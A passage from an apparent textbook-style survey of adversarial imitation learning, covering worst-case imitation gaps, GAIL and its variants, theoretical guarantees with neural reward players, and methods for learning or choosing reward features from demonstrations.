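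The true reward is usually unknown, so a worst-case guarantee has to cover the return distribution under every bounded reward. With S states, A actions, H steps and known dynamics, the paper proves that about SAH³/ε² recordings are enough, up to logarithmic factors. But this result assumes an oracle that finds the best policy among policies that may depend on the entire past. It is an open question whether such a policy can be computed efficiently, even approximately.

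## Computing the policy when the reward is a neural network

A larger reward class protects the learner only if the reward player can find the damaging rewards in it. In a hypothetical example, the reward depends only on the gap to the car ahead, in seconds.

| Distance | Expert's share of time | Learner's share of time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6 seconds | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
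| 10 seconds | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The reward network has three hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Together they produce a triangular reward that peaks at 1 at a distance of θ seconds and falls to 0 one second to either side. Training can change only θ.

The worst reward in this class is the bump at 10 seconds, with a gap of 0.30 per step. But gradient ascent from θ = 2.5 climbs to θ = 2, where the gap is 0.05. The learner responds by moving 5% of its time from 6 seconds to 2. The gap and slope at θ = 2 are then both zero, so training stops, even though the expert spends 30% of her time at a distance of 10 seconds and the learner spends none there.

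The payoff is still linear in the reward function. With the learner's original shares, the average of the bumps at 2 and 10 seconds has a gap of 0.175, halfway between their individual gaps of 0.05 and 0.30. Averaging their values of θ instead gives a bump at 6 seconds, with a gap of −0.35. The minimax theorem and the convex-hull argument concern reward functions, so they still hold. But gradient steps change the parameters, and the payoff as a function of the parameters can have several peaks with flat stretches between them.

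A linear reward avoids the problem. If the designers fix bumps at 2, 6 and 10 seconds as features and let the weights range over the unit ball, a formula gives the worst-case weights, and the worst-case gap is the length of the difference vector, 0.46.

### How a poor search enters the bound

Let g(r, π) be the imitation gap of policy π under reward r. Suppose the game has run for T rounds, with rewards r₁, …, r_T and policies π₁, …, π_T, and the learner follows one of these policies at random on each trip. Its worst-case gap is the largest average of g(r, π_t) over the rounds that any fixed r achieves. We can split it into two parts:

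worst-case gap = (worst-case gap − average of g(r_t, π_t)) + average of g(r_t, π_t).

The bracketed term is the reward player's average regret, the amount by which its announced rewards fell short of the best fixed reward in hindsight. The remaining average is at most the policy player's average regret, because that regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and the expert's policy is one of the candidates if the learner can carry it out.

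In practice the reward player sees recordings, not the expert's true return. If the recordings misjudge that return by at most e under every reward in the class, the error can enter once through the announced rewards and once through the worst one. Hence

worst-case gap ≤ reward player's average regret + policy player's average regret + 2e.

Shani and colleagues prove this inequality and then bound all three terms for tabular costs, where every state-action pair has its own cost between 0 and 1. Their cost player takes a gradient step towards the difference between the two occupancy measures and clips each entry back to that range. With S states, A actions, H steps, K episodes of practice and N recordings, the average gap is at most of order

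√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N),

up to logarithms. For 100 states, five actions and ten steps, each term falls to 1 after about 500 million episodes and 500,000 recordings respectively, ignoring constants.

Clipping is easy when the costs are stored in a table, but Shani and colleagues note that the corresponding projection can be much harder for other classes of costs, and that clipping a network's output can hurt its gradients. Their neural version therefore uses penalties to keep the costs small and smooth, and clips the costs only when passing them to the policy player. These measures help stabilise training, but the proof of small regret does not cover them. It also covers only the mixture of all policies, so an engineer who keeps just the last one needs a separate argument.

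### A trained discriminator gives a lower estimate

The reward player is often a discriminator, a network trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The gap under any reward it finds is at most the worst-case gap. A large gap is therefore proof of a problem, apart from sampling error, but a small one may only mean that the discriminator failed to find a worse reward. In the bump example, the measured gap ends at 0, while the true worst-case gap is 0.30. The difference is the reward player's regret, which nobody can calculate without knowing the worst reward.

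A result needs evidence that the search was nearly optimal. If the only evidence is that the discriminator's loss levelled off, the reported gap doesn't bound the gap for the other rewards in the class.

Training new discriminators against the finished policy is a useful check, because if one finds a larger gap, that gap replaces the old estimate. The check works well when the search space is small. If θ starts at random between 0 and 12 seconds, one attempt in six lands on the slope that leads to 10 seconds, and ten attempts all miss it only 16% of the time. If 20 inputs must all succeed, each with an independent one-in-six chance, one success takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

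Designers can also freeze all layers except the last, which makes the reward linear in the remaining weights. The worst-case gap on the recordings over those weights is then a norm that they can compute exactly, though it is only a lower estimate for the full network. In either case, designers should test the final reward on recordings that the search did not use, since a discriminator can also overfit its training data and make the gap look too large.

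A robot simulator's benchmark score is the return under one reward, so a high score shows that the gap is small for that reward but doesn't test the gap for other rewards.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The best-known method with a neural reward player dates from 2016. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from inverse reinforcement learning over all possible cost functions. To stop it from overfitting, they added a regularizer ψ, which works like a fee for choosing a reward. In terms of rewards, they prove that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to minimising

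max over r of [ J(πₑ, r) − J(π, r) − ψ(r) ] − H(π),

where H(π) measures the randomness of the policy's actions.

The choice of ψ determines the method. If ψ is zero inside a reward class and infinite outside it, the first term is the worst-case gap over that class. If ψ is constant, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon reject a constant ψ for large environments because most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and the learner would have to avoid all of them.

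GAIL lies between these two extremes. Its discriminator D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it out, GAIL replaces the bracket above with

max over D of E_expert[log D] + E_learner[log(1 − D)].

With r = −log(1 − D), the expression becomes the gap under r minus a penalty, which is the expert's average of r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ). The penalty is lowest, at 1.39, when r is 0.69, where the discriminator outputs D = 1/2. It rises to 2.45 at r = 0.1 and to 3.05 at r = 3, so it penalises extreme rewards on the expert's behaviour.

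With the best possible discriminator, this objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL as minimising that divergence minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. By a standard inequality, the gap per step under any reward between 0 and 1 is at most the square root of twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.005 limits the gap to 0.1. But any discriminator other than the best one underestimates the divergence, so a bound computed from that estimate is not guaranteed to hold.

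The training procedure alternates between two players:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Update the discriminator by gradient steps so that it separates these trajectories from the expert's.
3. Use the discriminator's output as the reward for one step of trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

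An earlier algorithm by Ho and others used the same alternation with linear costs, for which a simple formula gives the worst cost in every round. GAIL dropped that exact step to imitate experts whose behaviour the linear costs did not describe well. Its duality theorem requires the regularizer to be convex over the set of all cost functions. Ho and Ermon call this condition mild because it does not involve the network's parameters. For the same reason, the theorem describes the optimum over all cost functions and does not show that gradient steps on a network will reach it.

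GAIL performed much better than competing methods on simulated robots, but it is unclear whether the neural reward was essential. Shani and colleagues compared linear and neural costs on similar tasks, with ten expert trajectories each. The linear version scored almost as well as the neural one, and both outperformed GAIL. They suggest that a linear cost may be enough to produce a good policy even when it can't represent the true cost. Designers who need a certificate have another reason to try the linear version first, because they can compute its worst-case gap.

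### Very wide networks

One way to recover a guarantee is to make the network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a reward network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The input weights start at random values, and the output weights are random signs that never change.

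If the input weights stay close to their starting values, most units stay on or off for the same inputs throughout training. The output is then approximately a weighted sum of fixed features, each a single coordinate of the input switched on or off by a random unit. The reward is therefore approximately linear again, but with random features instead of the ones the designers listed.

The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely, assuming that the expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus. In each round, it updates the estimated action values once and adjusts the policy accordingly, rather than solving a full planning problem, and then takes one gradient step on the reward. The method is called two-timescale because its step sizes let the policy adapt faster than the reward changes.

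Two results lead to global optimality. First, the average squared length of the reward gradient falls like K^(−1/8) in the number of rounds K, plus errors from the finite width m, the slowest of which falls like m^(−1/4). Second, the objective is concave in the parameters up to an error of order m^(−1/2). The algorithm therefore approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, and in the limit of infinite width such a point is a global optimum. The paper states the concavity result for all parameter values, but that result can hold only near the starting values, because a unit that switches on during training bends the objective.

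A small gradient implies a guarantee for rewards that are linear in the reward network's partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is a function of the state and action, and the gradient is the difference between the expert's and the learner's totals of these functions. If the gradient has length ε, the gap between expert and learner is at most ε under every weighted sum of the derivatives whose weight vector has length at most 1. However, the derivatives may not capture what matters. For the bump at θ = 2.5, the derivative is nonzero only at 2 seconds, so the guarantee does not cover differences at 10 seconds.

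The rates are far too slow for practical use. Ignoring constants, reaching a gradient of length 0.1 (squared length 0.01) takes about 10¹⁶ rounds and 10⁸ hidden units. The theorems also assume a finite set of actions, behaviour that quickly stops depending on its starting point, and a regularity condition on the value functions that Zhang and colleagues call strong.

Their corollary on the number of demonstrations also calls for caution. The required number shrinks with the square of the network's width, and it is below one when γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the width is 10,000 units. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a reward that the algorithm chose using the same demonstrations, without accounting for that choice.

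The experiments used a different system, with two hidden layers of 64 units, continuous actions, and ten episodes of policy training before every reward step. With a single expert trajectory per task, the method reached 83% to nearly 100% of the expert's score on four simulated robots, compared with 19% to 77% for GAIL. These results are good evidence for the training procedure, but they do not test the theorem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the need for very wide networks as a limitation.

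### Methods that assume a good optimiser

OPT-AIL (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and the model-based method MB-AIL (Li and colleagues) allow general classes of rewards. Their guarantees rely on an assumed optimiser to search for a bad reward. The bounds include the optimiser's error, but there is no proof that the search succeeds.

A round of MB-AIL has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
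2. Choose a new reward with a no-regret method, using the learner's total in every episode so far and the expert's average total.
3. Keep every model of the dynamics that explains the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one.
4. Choose the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest return under the new reward.

The last step encourages exploration, because when a policy does worse than its model predicted, the resulting data rules out that model. OPT-AIL uses optimistic estimates of action values instead of a learned model of the dynamics, and its reward player optimises a separate reward for each time step.

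With returns between 0 and 1, the theorem for MB-AIL guarantees a worst-case gap of at most ε after about

σ²(d log P + log R) / ε²

episodes, leaving out lower-order terms and the optimiser's own contribution. Here σ² is the largest variance of the return, P and R measure the sizes of the model class and the reward class, and d is the eluder dimension. The theorem assumes that the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy all lie in their classes.

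For the reward step, Li and colleagues suggest follow-the-regularized-leader, which picks the reward that would have done best over all earlier rounds, after a penalty that keeps it from changing too abruptly. When the reward class is convex, this problem is tractable and the regret is small. For a network, it requires finding a global optimum over the parameters in every round, which gradient steps may fail to do. If the optimiser leaves an average error of ε_opt, the guarantee becomes ε + ε_opt, and for a practical network ε_opt is unknown. Step 4 assumes a second exact optimiser, which has to search over policies and models at the same time.

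The eluder dimension can also be enormous. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, at each one, some function in the class can be large there but close to zero at all the earlier ones. For linear functions, it is roughly the number of features. For bumps, every position that does not overlap the earlier ones extends the sequence. With 20 input coordinates and ten positions along each, there are 10²⁰ positions, and a network needs only 61 ReLU units to place a bump at any one of them. MB-AIL's dimension concerns errors in the dynamics, so a model class that allows an unexpected pothole at any one of those positions causes the same difficulty.

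In their experiments, Li and colleagues used deep networks, 64 expert trajectories per task and three random seeds. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Expert | Copying actions | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

The humanoid result is impressive and suggests that a learned model of the dynamics helps on a hard control problem, but the scores don't measure ε_opt.

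### A faster rate for a regularised gap

Dually Regularized AIL (Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) penalises both players. For fixed penalties, its bound on the regularised gap is of order 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of expert recordings. This rate does not carry over to the ordinary imitation gap.

A one-dimensional example shows why a penalty makes the loss from estimation error shrink faster with more data. Suppose the reward player picks a number r to maximise Δr − αr²/2, where Δ is the true difference between expert and learner. The best choice is r = Δ/α. If the estimate of Δ from the recordings is off by e, the player picks (Δ + e)/α and loses e²/(2α). With α = 1 and e = 0.1, the loss is 0.005. Since e shrinks like 1/√N, the loss shrinks like 1/N. The policy player's penalty has a similar effect on errors in the estimated action values.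 But the loss is proportional to 1/α, so the advantage disappears as the penalty goes to zero.

The assumptions exclude most practical networks. The reward class must be convex, and a class of fixed-size networks generally isn't. The value class must satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that the sum of any reward in the reward class, the penalty adjustment and the expected value of the next state must be in the value class. Enlarging the value class can break this condition, because the new functions must satisfy it too.

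The bound also contains the eluder dimension of the reward class, divided by K. In a class that can place a bump at any of 10²⁰ positions, this dimension grows as fast as K until K reaches 10²⁰, so the bound does not shrink before then. Freezing a network's lower layers gives a convex reward class of limited dimension, but the value functions still have to meet their own condition. Even then, the number of practice episodes grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so going from ten steps to 100 multiplies it by 100,000. The main text has no experiments showing how the method behaves with an ordinary network.

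### Starting from a copied policy

The bounds so far are for training that starts from an arbitrary reward and policy. A common shortcut is to train the policy to copy the expert's actions first and then continue with adversarial training, but the policy often gets worse as soon as the second stage begins. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reward, which still starts at random and so gives the policy a poor training signal.

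Their remedy is to use the logarithm of the copied policy's action probabilities as the first reward. If the expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus, the logarithm of her action probability differs from the true reward only by terms that cancel along a trajectory, so both rank policies the same way. For example, an expert who turns left 80% of the time and right 20% values turning left more than turning right by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, counting everything that follows. One round of copying therefore gives both players a starting point.

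Xu and colleagues prove that the error from the initial reward is then at most of order

C·S·A·H² / (K·N),

up to logarithms. C is the largest ratio, over states and time steps, between how often the copied policy and the expert visit a state. It can be very large, because small copying errors accumulate and lead to situations the expert rarely meets. If she reaches some state once in a million trips and the copy reaches it once in a hundred, C is at least 10,000.

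The possible saving is limited because, with rewards between 0 and 1, a random first reward never adds more than 2H/K to the bound. It therefore matters mainly early in training. For 100 states, five actions, ten steps and C = 10,000, the new term is smaller than 2H/K only with more than about 25 million recordings, ignoring constants and logarithms. Either way, the error from having finitely many recordings remains of order √(S·A·H²/N).

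These results hold when the states and actions form a finite table and the reward player finds the exact worst reward in every round after the first. Neither condition holds for a practical network, and Xu and colleagues leave the extension to function approximation open.

In tests with neural networks on eight simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, the method learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods. On four tasks it came close to the expert with far less practice. Pretraining the policy alone was hardly better than no pretraining, as the theory predicts. The experts were trained with DrQ-v2, a reinforcement learning algorithm without an entropy bonus, so the method seems to work even when its model of the expert is wrong.

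## Learning the features from data

In the turn-signal example, the designers had to think of multiplying "turning" by "indicator on". A computer could search for such combinations, or learn features directly from sensor data. The linear recipe works on any features, but its guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of them (their span). The guarantee that can be proved also depends on how much the designers fix before they look at the recordings.

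| Where the features come from | What a guarantee can cover | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A list of candidate maps | Every reward that is linear in any map on the list | The right map is on the list |
| Pretraining for another purpose | Every reward that is linear in the frozen features | The true reward is one of them, with weights of known size |
| Training together with the policy | Rewards linear in the final features, if the estimate of the expert's totals allows for how training chose them | The same, for features nobody has seen in advance |

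### A list of candidate maps

Suppose the designers have N candidate feature maps with k features each. The true reward is linear in one of them, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, but they don't know which one. They can join the maps into one list of Nk features and match every total on it. Hoeffding's inequality now has to cover Nk averages instead of k, so the sufficient number of demonstrations becomes

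m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2Nk/δ).

With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, a single map of 10 features needs 200 · ln(400), or about 1,200 demonstrations. A list of 1,000 such maps needs 200 · ln(400,000), or about 2,600, which is only about twice as many.

The designers never have to find out which map is right, which the recordings might not reveal anyway.

Joining the maps is a bad idea if the weights range over the unit ball, because a single ball over all 10,000 features also contains weightings that mix hundreds of maps. This raises the sufficient number of demonstrations to about 26 million. The designers should instead keep the maps separate and let the reward player pick the one with the longest difference vector. About 26,000 demonstrations are then enough, compared with 12,000 for one map.

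The computation per round, however, grows in proportion to the number of features. The reward player has to compare 10,000 totals instead of 10, and every feature has to be computed in every state the learner visits. With multiplicative weights, the number of rounds also grows by a factor of three or four.

A longer list also gives the learner more features to match. If one of the 999 irrelevant maps contains a feature on which the learner always falls 5 short of the expert, the worst-case gap is at least 5, however well the learner matches the expert on the right map.

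### Unknown features in the dynamics

Research on unknown dynamics makes a similar assumption. In a low-rank Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are dot products, as in the linear Markov decision processes of Moulin and colleagues,

P(s′ | s, a) = φ*(s, a) · ν*(s′),

but the learner knows neither φ* nor ν*. It receives a class Φ of candidate maps, and the proofs assume that φ* is in the class. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, note that the size of Φ enters their bound only through its logarithm, and that a covering number can replace it if Φ is infinite. If Φ does not contain φ*, their guarantee does not apply.

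These learners have much the same task as the policy player in the imitation game, who has to find good policies for rewards that keep changing, though they observe rewards and so are not imitating anyone. *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) bounds the total regret over T episodes when an adversary chooses the losses. The table converts three of the paper's bounds into the number of episodes needed to bring average regret down to 0.1, ignoring constants and all other factors.

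| What the learner sees | Losses allowed | Total regret | Episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss function | Any | T^(2/3) | 1,000 | Efficient with an optimisation oracle |
| Losses along its own path | Linear in unknown features | T^(2/3) | 1,000 | Inefficient |
| Losses along its own path | Linear in unknown features | T^(4/5) | 100,000 | Efficient with an optimisation oracle |

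The inefficient entry includes an algorithm that keeps a separate probability for every policy it considers. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. An optimisation oracle is a routine that the proof assumes can solve certain problems over Φ. For neural networks, assuming such a routine exists is the same kind of assumption as a perfect search for the worst reward.

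In imitation, the policy player sees the whole reward function in each round, so the first row is the closest match. But the theorem in that row assumes that the adversary fixes all the losses before the first episode, whereas in imitation the reward player reacts to what the learner does. Applying the theorem to imitation would therefore require a further argument.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues study a learner that has to maximise one total while keeping another above a threshold. After K rounds, their bound on both the regret and the shortfall is of order K^(3/4), compared with K^(1/2) when the features are known. Guaranteeing an average of 0.1 per round therefore takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100, again ignoring constants. Each round also includes 2H exploratory trips that the regret does not count. They leave open whether the problem itself is harder when the features are unknown. Their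 experiments replace the theorem's worst-case search with a simpler method that trains the features to predict the next state, which the theorem does not cover.

### Adding one feature at a time

The designers can start with a few features instead of writing out a long list in advance. They find a policy that matches those features, then search a large class of functions for one that separates the expert from the learner. They add that function to the list and solve again. In the turn-signal example, the search would find the missing product, "turning with the indicator on".

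The search is a classification problem. Draw state-action pairs equally often from the expert and the learner, with later steps discounted as usual, and let a function h output 1 for the pairs it attributes to the expert and 0 for the rest. Its accuracy is

1/2 + (1 − γ)/2 · (imitation gap under the reward h).

At γ = 0.9, a gap of 1 corresponds to 55% accuracy. If the class contains 1 − h for every h, and no function in it is more than 55% accurate, then the gap is at most 1 under every reward in the class. By the convex-hull argument, the same bound holds for every weighted sum of these functions in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, even if the sum uses functions that the algorithm never added to its list.

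But this works only if the search is exhaustive. With 20 on/off features, there are 583,568 conditions that specify the settings of up to five of them, such as "turning, indicator off, not braking". A computer can check them all, and the usual bound requires about 3,400 demonstrations. If training a large decision tree or a neural network reveals no difference, that proves much less, because the training may have missed one.

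Stepwise construction is the reward player's counterpart to Frank–Wolfe. Each step of Frank–Wolfe solves a planning problem and adds the resulting policy to a mixture. Each step of stepwise construction solves a classification problem, which is a linear problem over a class of functions, and adds the resulting function to a weighted sum.

An early version appears in work by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. They extended maximum margin planning, which looks for costs, linear in given features, that make the expert's path cheaper than every other path by a margin. Each round of their method, MMPBoost, works as follows:

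1. Fit the costs with the current features, then lower them everywhere off the expert's path, so that only a clear preference for that path survives.
2. Plan the cheapest path under these costs.
3. Train a classifier to tell points on the planned path from points on the expert's path.
4. Apply the classifier to every location on the map and add its output as a new feature.

In one test, people drew paths on overhead photographs, and the only features were a constant and the brightness of the image at several levels of blur. No linear combination of these makes a useful cost map, and the linear method planned nearly straight lines. The first feature that MMPBoost added was roughly a road detector. On a new image, MMPBoost did much better than the linear method, and it also beat a version of the linear method that used hand-made features. On an outdoor robot, Ratliff and colleagues started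 MMPBoost with the engineers' features, and within a few rounds its average loss was lower than that of a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The comparison uses the 301 examples in their data set, apparently the same ones that MMPBoost trained on, which would favour it.

Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), instead build features as logical conjunctions of simple components. Their algorithm alternates between finding where the current features fail to explain the expert and fitting a regression tree that supplies better ones. They compared it with MMPBoost on a simulated highway where many of the available features were irrelevant. These are the results for imitating a law-abiding driver:

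| Method | Distance from expert's features | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 2.41 |
| Logical conjunctions | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one relevant speed feature | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Random policy | 0.220 | 1.05 |

With all the features available, boosting did not improve on the linear method. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant features and to the classifier, which compares only two paths, whereas their own optimisation considers every state. The version that started with a speed feature matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert did not do.

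Neither method searches a class exhaustively, so the 55% argument does not apply to them. Ratliff's thesis, *Learning to Search*, claims strong generalization and regret bounds for the linear setting but describes the nonlinear extensions only as practical and effective.

### When the same recordings choose the features

A search for differences also finds ones that are due to chance. Suppose that before every trip an expert tosses a coin for each of 10,000 arbitrary choices, such as which of two equivalent streets to take. Each choice is a feature whose total at γ = 0.9 is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so its true average is 5. After 100 recordings, most of the averages are within 1 of the true value, but the most lopsided coin has typically landed on the same side about 70 times. If that side is heads, the search picks this feature and the learner matches its recorded average of 7. The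 measured gap is then zero, but the true gap is 2 under a reward that penalizes the choice made on heads.

The earlier bounds on the number of demonstrations assume that the features were fixed before the demonstrations were recorded. If the designers used the demonstrations to help choose the features, they have two options.

- They can split the data, choosing the features with one part and estimating the expert's totals with the other. For 10 chosen features, the second part needs about 1,200 recordings.
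- They can use a bound that covers every feature the search might have picked. For 10,000 candidates, that is the 2,600 demonstrations from the joined list.

Splitting the recordings into two equal parts takes 2,400 in total, so it saves almost nothing here. Its guarantee also covers only rewards on the 10 chosen features, while the uniform bound allows one for all 10,000. The uniform bound is therefore the better choice for a finite list. Splitting is more useful for large neural networks, where a uniform bound is often too loose to be informative. But if the designers add another feature after seeing the result on the second part, they need new recordings, because that part is no longer independent of their choice of features.

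*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for robots that uses the same recordings to choose the features and to supply the feature totals that the learner has to match. The method starts with a large set of candidate features, made up of the state variables and their second- and third-order terms. It assumes that the expert follows higher-reward trajectories more often. Since the recordings don't include rewards, it estimates how probable each recorded trajectory is, ranks the features by how well their totals predict that probability, and keeps the best.

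The learned rewards are short and work well. For a simulated two-legged walker, Baimukashev and colleagues' reward has 16 weights, whereas the adversarial methods they compare it with use a network with 609 parameters. Their learner scored 3,108 and the expert scored 4,242. The learner scored 1,157 when the features were just the state variables and 1,233 with hand-picked features, and the better of two adversarial methods scored 1,856. The researchers warn that matching a large set of features can fail because of spurious correlations, and they use cross-validation and added noise to limit overfitting. These measures probably help, but they don't replace a bound on the expert's totals.

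The ranking can also leave out harm. If the expert never harms anyone, the total for harm is zero in every recording, so it cannot predict which trajectories are more probable. The method adds some trajectories from a half-trained policy and labels them improbable, so harm can make the list only if that policy happens to cause some.

### Features pretrained for another purpose

A designer might take a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and use its 512 outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as features for a driving task. If nobody adjusts the network to the new recordings, the features count as fixed, and the proof applies regardless of what the network was trained for. About 2,000 demonstrations are then enough for weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

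The assumption about the weights is much harder to defend when the features are learned. A designer who lists the features by hand can argue that a collision is at most 1,000 times as bad as a second in the wrong lane, but nobody can make such an argument about output 317 of a network. If the true reward is in the span of the features but needs a total weight of 30, the same guarantee requires 900 times as many demonstrations, or about 1.8 million.

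Designers can at least test a pretrained map on other tasks whose rewards they know. They fit each known reward to the features over a wide range of states, including bad ones, and measure the remaining error and the total weight. A good fit supports using the map for similar rewards. If the fit is poor, designers have reason to look for another map before recording any demonstrations.

### Learning the features together with the policy

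*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) introduced successor feature matching, which learns the features, the successor features and the policy at the same time. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted feature totals starting from state s and action a. Their average over the starting states and the policy's first action equals the feature expectations μ.

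For weights in a ball, the worst reward points along μₑ − μₗ, as in Abbeel and Ng's projection method. The algorithm therefore needs no separate reward network. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and store the observed transitions.
2. Compute the expert's feature totals from the demonstrations, using the current feature network.
3. Update a second network that predicts ψ. Its target is the current features plus γ times its own prediction for the next step.
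4. Estimate μₗ and set w = μₑ − μₗ.
5. Change the policy so that it chooses actions with a higher ψ · w.
6. Update the feature network with a loss of its own.

Step 4 uses a neat identity. Let ψ(s) be the average of ψ(s, a) over the policy's actions. Then

μₗ = E[ψ(s) − γψ(s′)] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over stored transitions from s to s′. Along a trajectory the discounted terms cancel in pairs until only the starting state's value is left, so transitions from old policies will do. However, the cancellation requires that a transition at step t counts γᵗ times as much as the first. Drawing uniformly from long episodes gives something closer to the average of ψ over all visited states.

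If the features don't depend on the action, the demonstrations don't need to include the expert's actions. Jain and colleagues tested successor feature matching on ten simulated control tasks, using a single demonstration of each that consisted only of states. They ran every task with ten random seeds and a million steps of practice. The method's average normalised return was 16% higher than the best competitor's, and its advantage was largest on a four-legged robot. On one running task with a two-legged cheetah, however, it scored 649 and an adversarial method scored 782.

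They also compared six ways of training the features. Averaging their results for each robot gives:

| What the feature network learns to do | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Four-legged robot (4 tasks) | Walker (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | 797 | 793 | 834 |
| Separate the expert from the learner | 593 | 781 | 750 |
| Reconstruct the state | 762 | 639 | 747 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 654 | 605 | 452 |
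| Estimate travel time between states | 681 | 210 | 786 |
| Predict the action taken | 765 | 155 | 850 |

Features that predict actions did best on the walker but far worse than random features on the four-legged robot. Jain and colleagues suspect that such features are hard to learn for that robot. Without the true scores, a designer would have had no obvious way to choose which kind of features to use.

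The method's guarantee depends on the expert's reward lying in the span of the learned features. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged information. They "posit" that features that distinguish many behaviours will be rich enough, and treat their scores as confirmation. The scores support this for ten benchmark rewards, but a different reward on the same robot could fall outside the span.

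A single demonstration can't support a worst-case bound either. With features of length at most 1, γ = 0.99 and m demonstrations, the general bound on the average estimation error is 100/√m. For m = 1 the bound is 100, which is the maximum length of a vector of feature totals. The method probably works with one demonstration because a trained simulated expert behaves much the same on every run. One version of the algorithm also uses the demonstration to choose which saved policy to keep, so the final feature distance is not an independent check.

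Designers can obtain a guarantee by freezing the features after training and comparing the expert's feature totals, estimated from fresh recordings, with the learner's, estimated from fresh trips. The distance between these totals, plus an allowance for sampling error, bounds the gap between expert and learner for rewards in the span of the frozen features. Training features to separate the expert from the learner does not extend this guarantee to a larger class of rewards, because each update overwrites the old features. Stepwise construction keeps the old features on the list, so the learner cannot go back to an earlier mistake.

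### Features that predict well but miss the reward

Most losses for learning features train a network to predict something, so the network may not learn a feature that is useless for that prediction but essential to the reward. Which features it misses depends on what it has to predict.

**The next state.** Suppose pedestrians stand beside half of all puddles, independently of everything that happened before. A puddle slows the car down, but a pedestrian doesn't affect where the car goes next, so a network can ignore pedestrians without predicting the next state any less accurately. The expert drives through a puddle only when nobody is near it, while the learner does so only when somebody is. Both drive through half the puddles and match on every learned feature, but the learner splashes every pedestrian it passes.

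A network can learn features by predicting the action from the states before and after it. In driving, the car's change of speed shows that the driver braked, so the network can make this prediction without the colour of the traffic light. A learner that matches the resulting features may brake as often as the expert but not at red lights.

A network trained to predict the expert's next action needs a feature for the light, because the expert reacts to it. But if she never drives on the pavement, a feature for being on the pavement is zero in every recording and doesn't improve the prediction.

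Low-rank models can have the first of these problems. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in the features that govern the dynamics, and note that this excludes rewards unrelated to those dynamics. Liu, Wei and colleagues point out that if the losses depend on other features, one can combine the two sets. This works mathematically as long as the candidate class contains the combined map, but in imitation learning somebody has to think of the missing features first.

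Reconstructing the whole state preserves all its information but does not ensure that the linear guarantee covers every reward. In the turn-signal example, the two original features describe the state completely, yet the guarantee does not cover a reward based on their product.

### Asking people or language models

Designers can also ask a person or a language model for features. A driving instructor can list what matters on the road, and a language model can propose hundreds of candidates and write a short program for each. If this happens before anyone looks at the recordings, the result is an ordinary fixed list. Since long lists need few extra demonstrations, it makes sense to ask for many proposals and keep them all, unless the learner clearly can't match some of them. If the language model is given the recordings first and tailors its proposals to them, the designers need fresh recordings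 for the estimate.

The programs need testing too. A function called "collision" might check only the front bumper, in which case a guarantee for the listed features doesn't cover collisions from the side. Designers can test each program by running it on trips where they already know what happened.

People can also reveal which features are missing from a list. If a person clearly prefers one of two trips with the same feature totals, either the list is incomplete or the person is mistaken. For example, suppose arrival is the only feature, and a cyclist was injured on one of two successful trips. A rater who sees the injury can say what to add. The trip with the injury has to come from the learner or another careless driver, because a good expert's recordings contain no injured cyclists.
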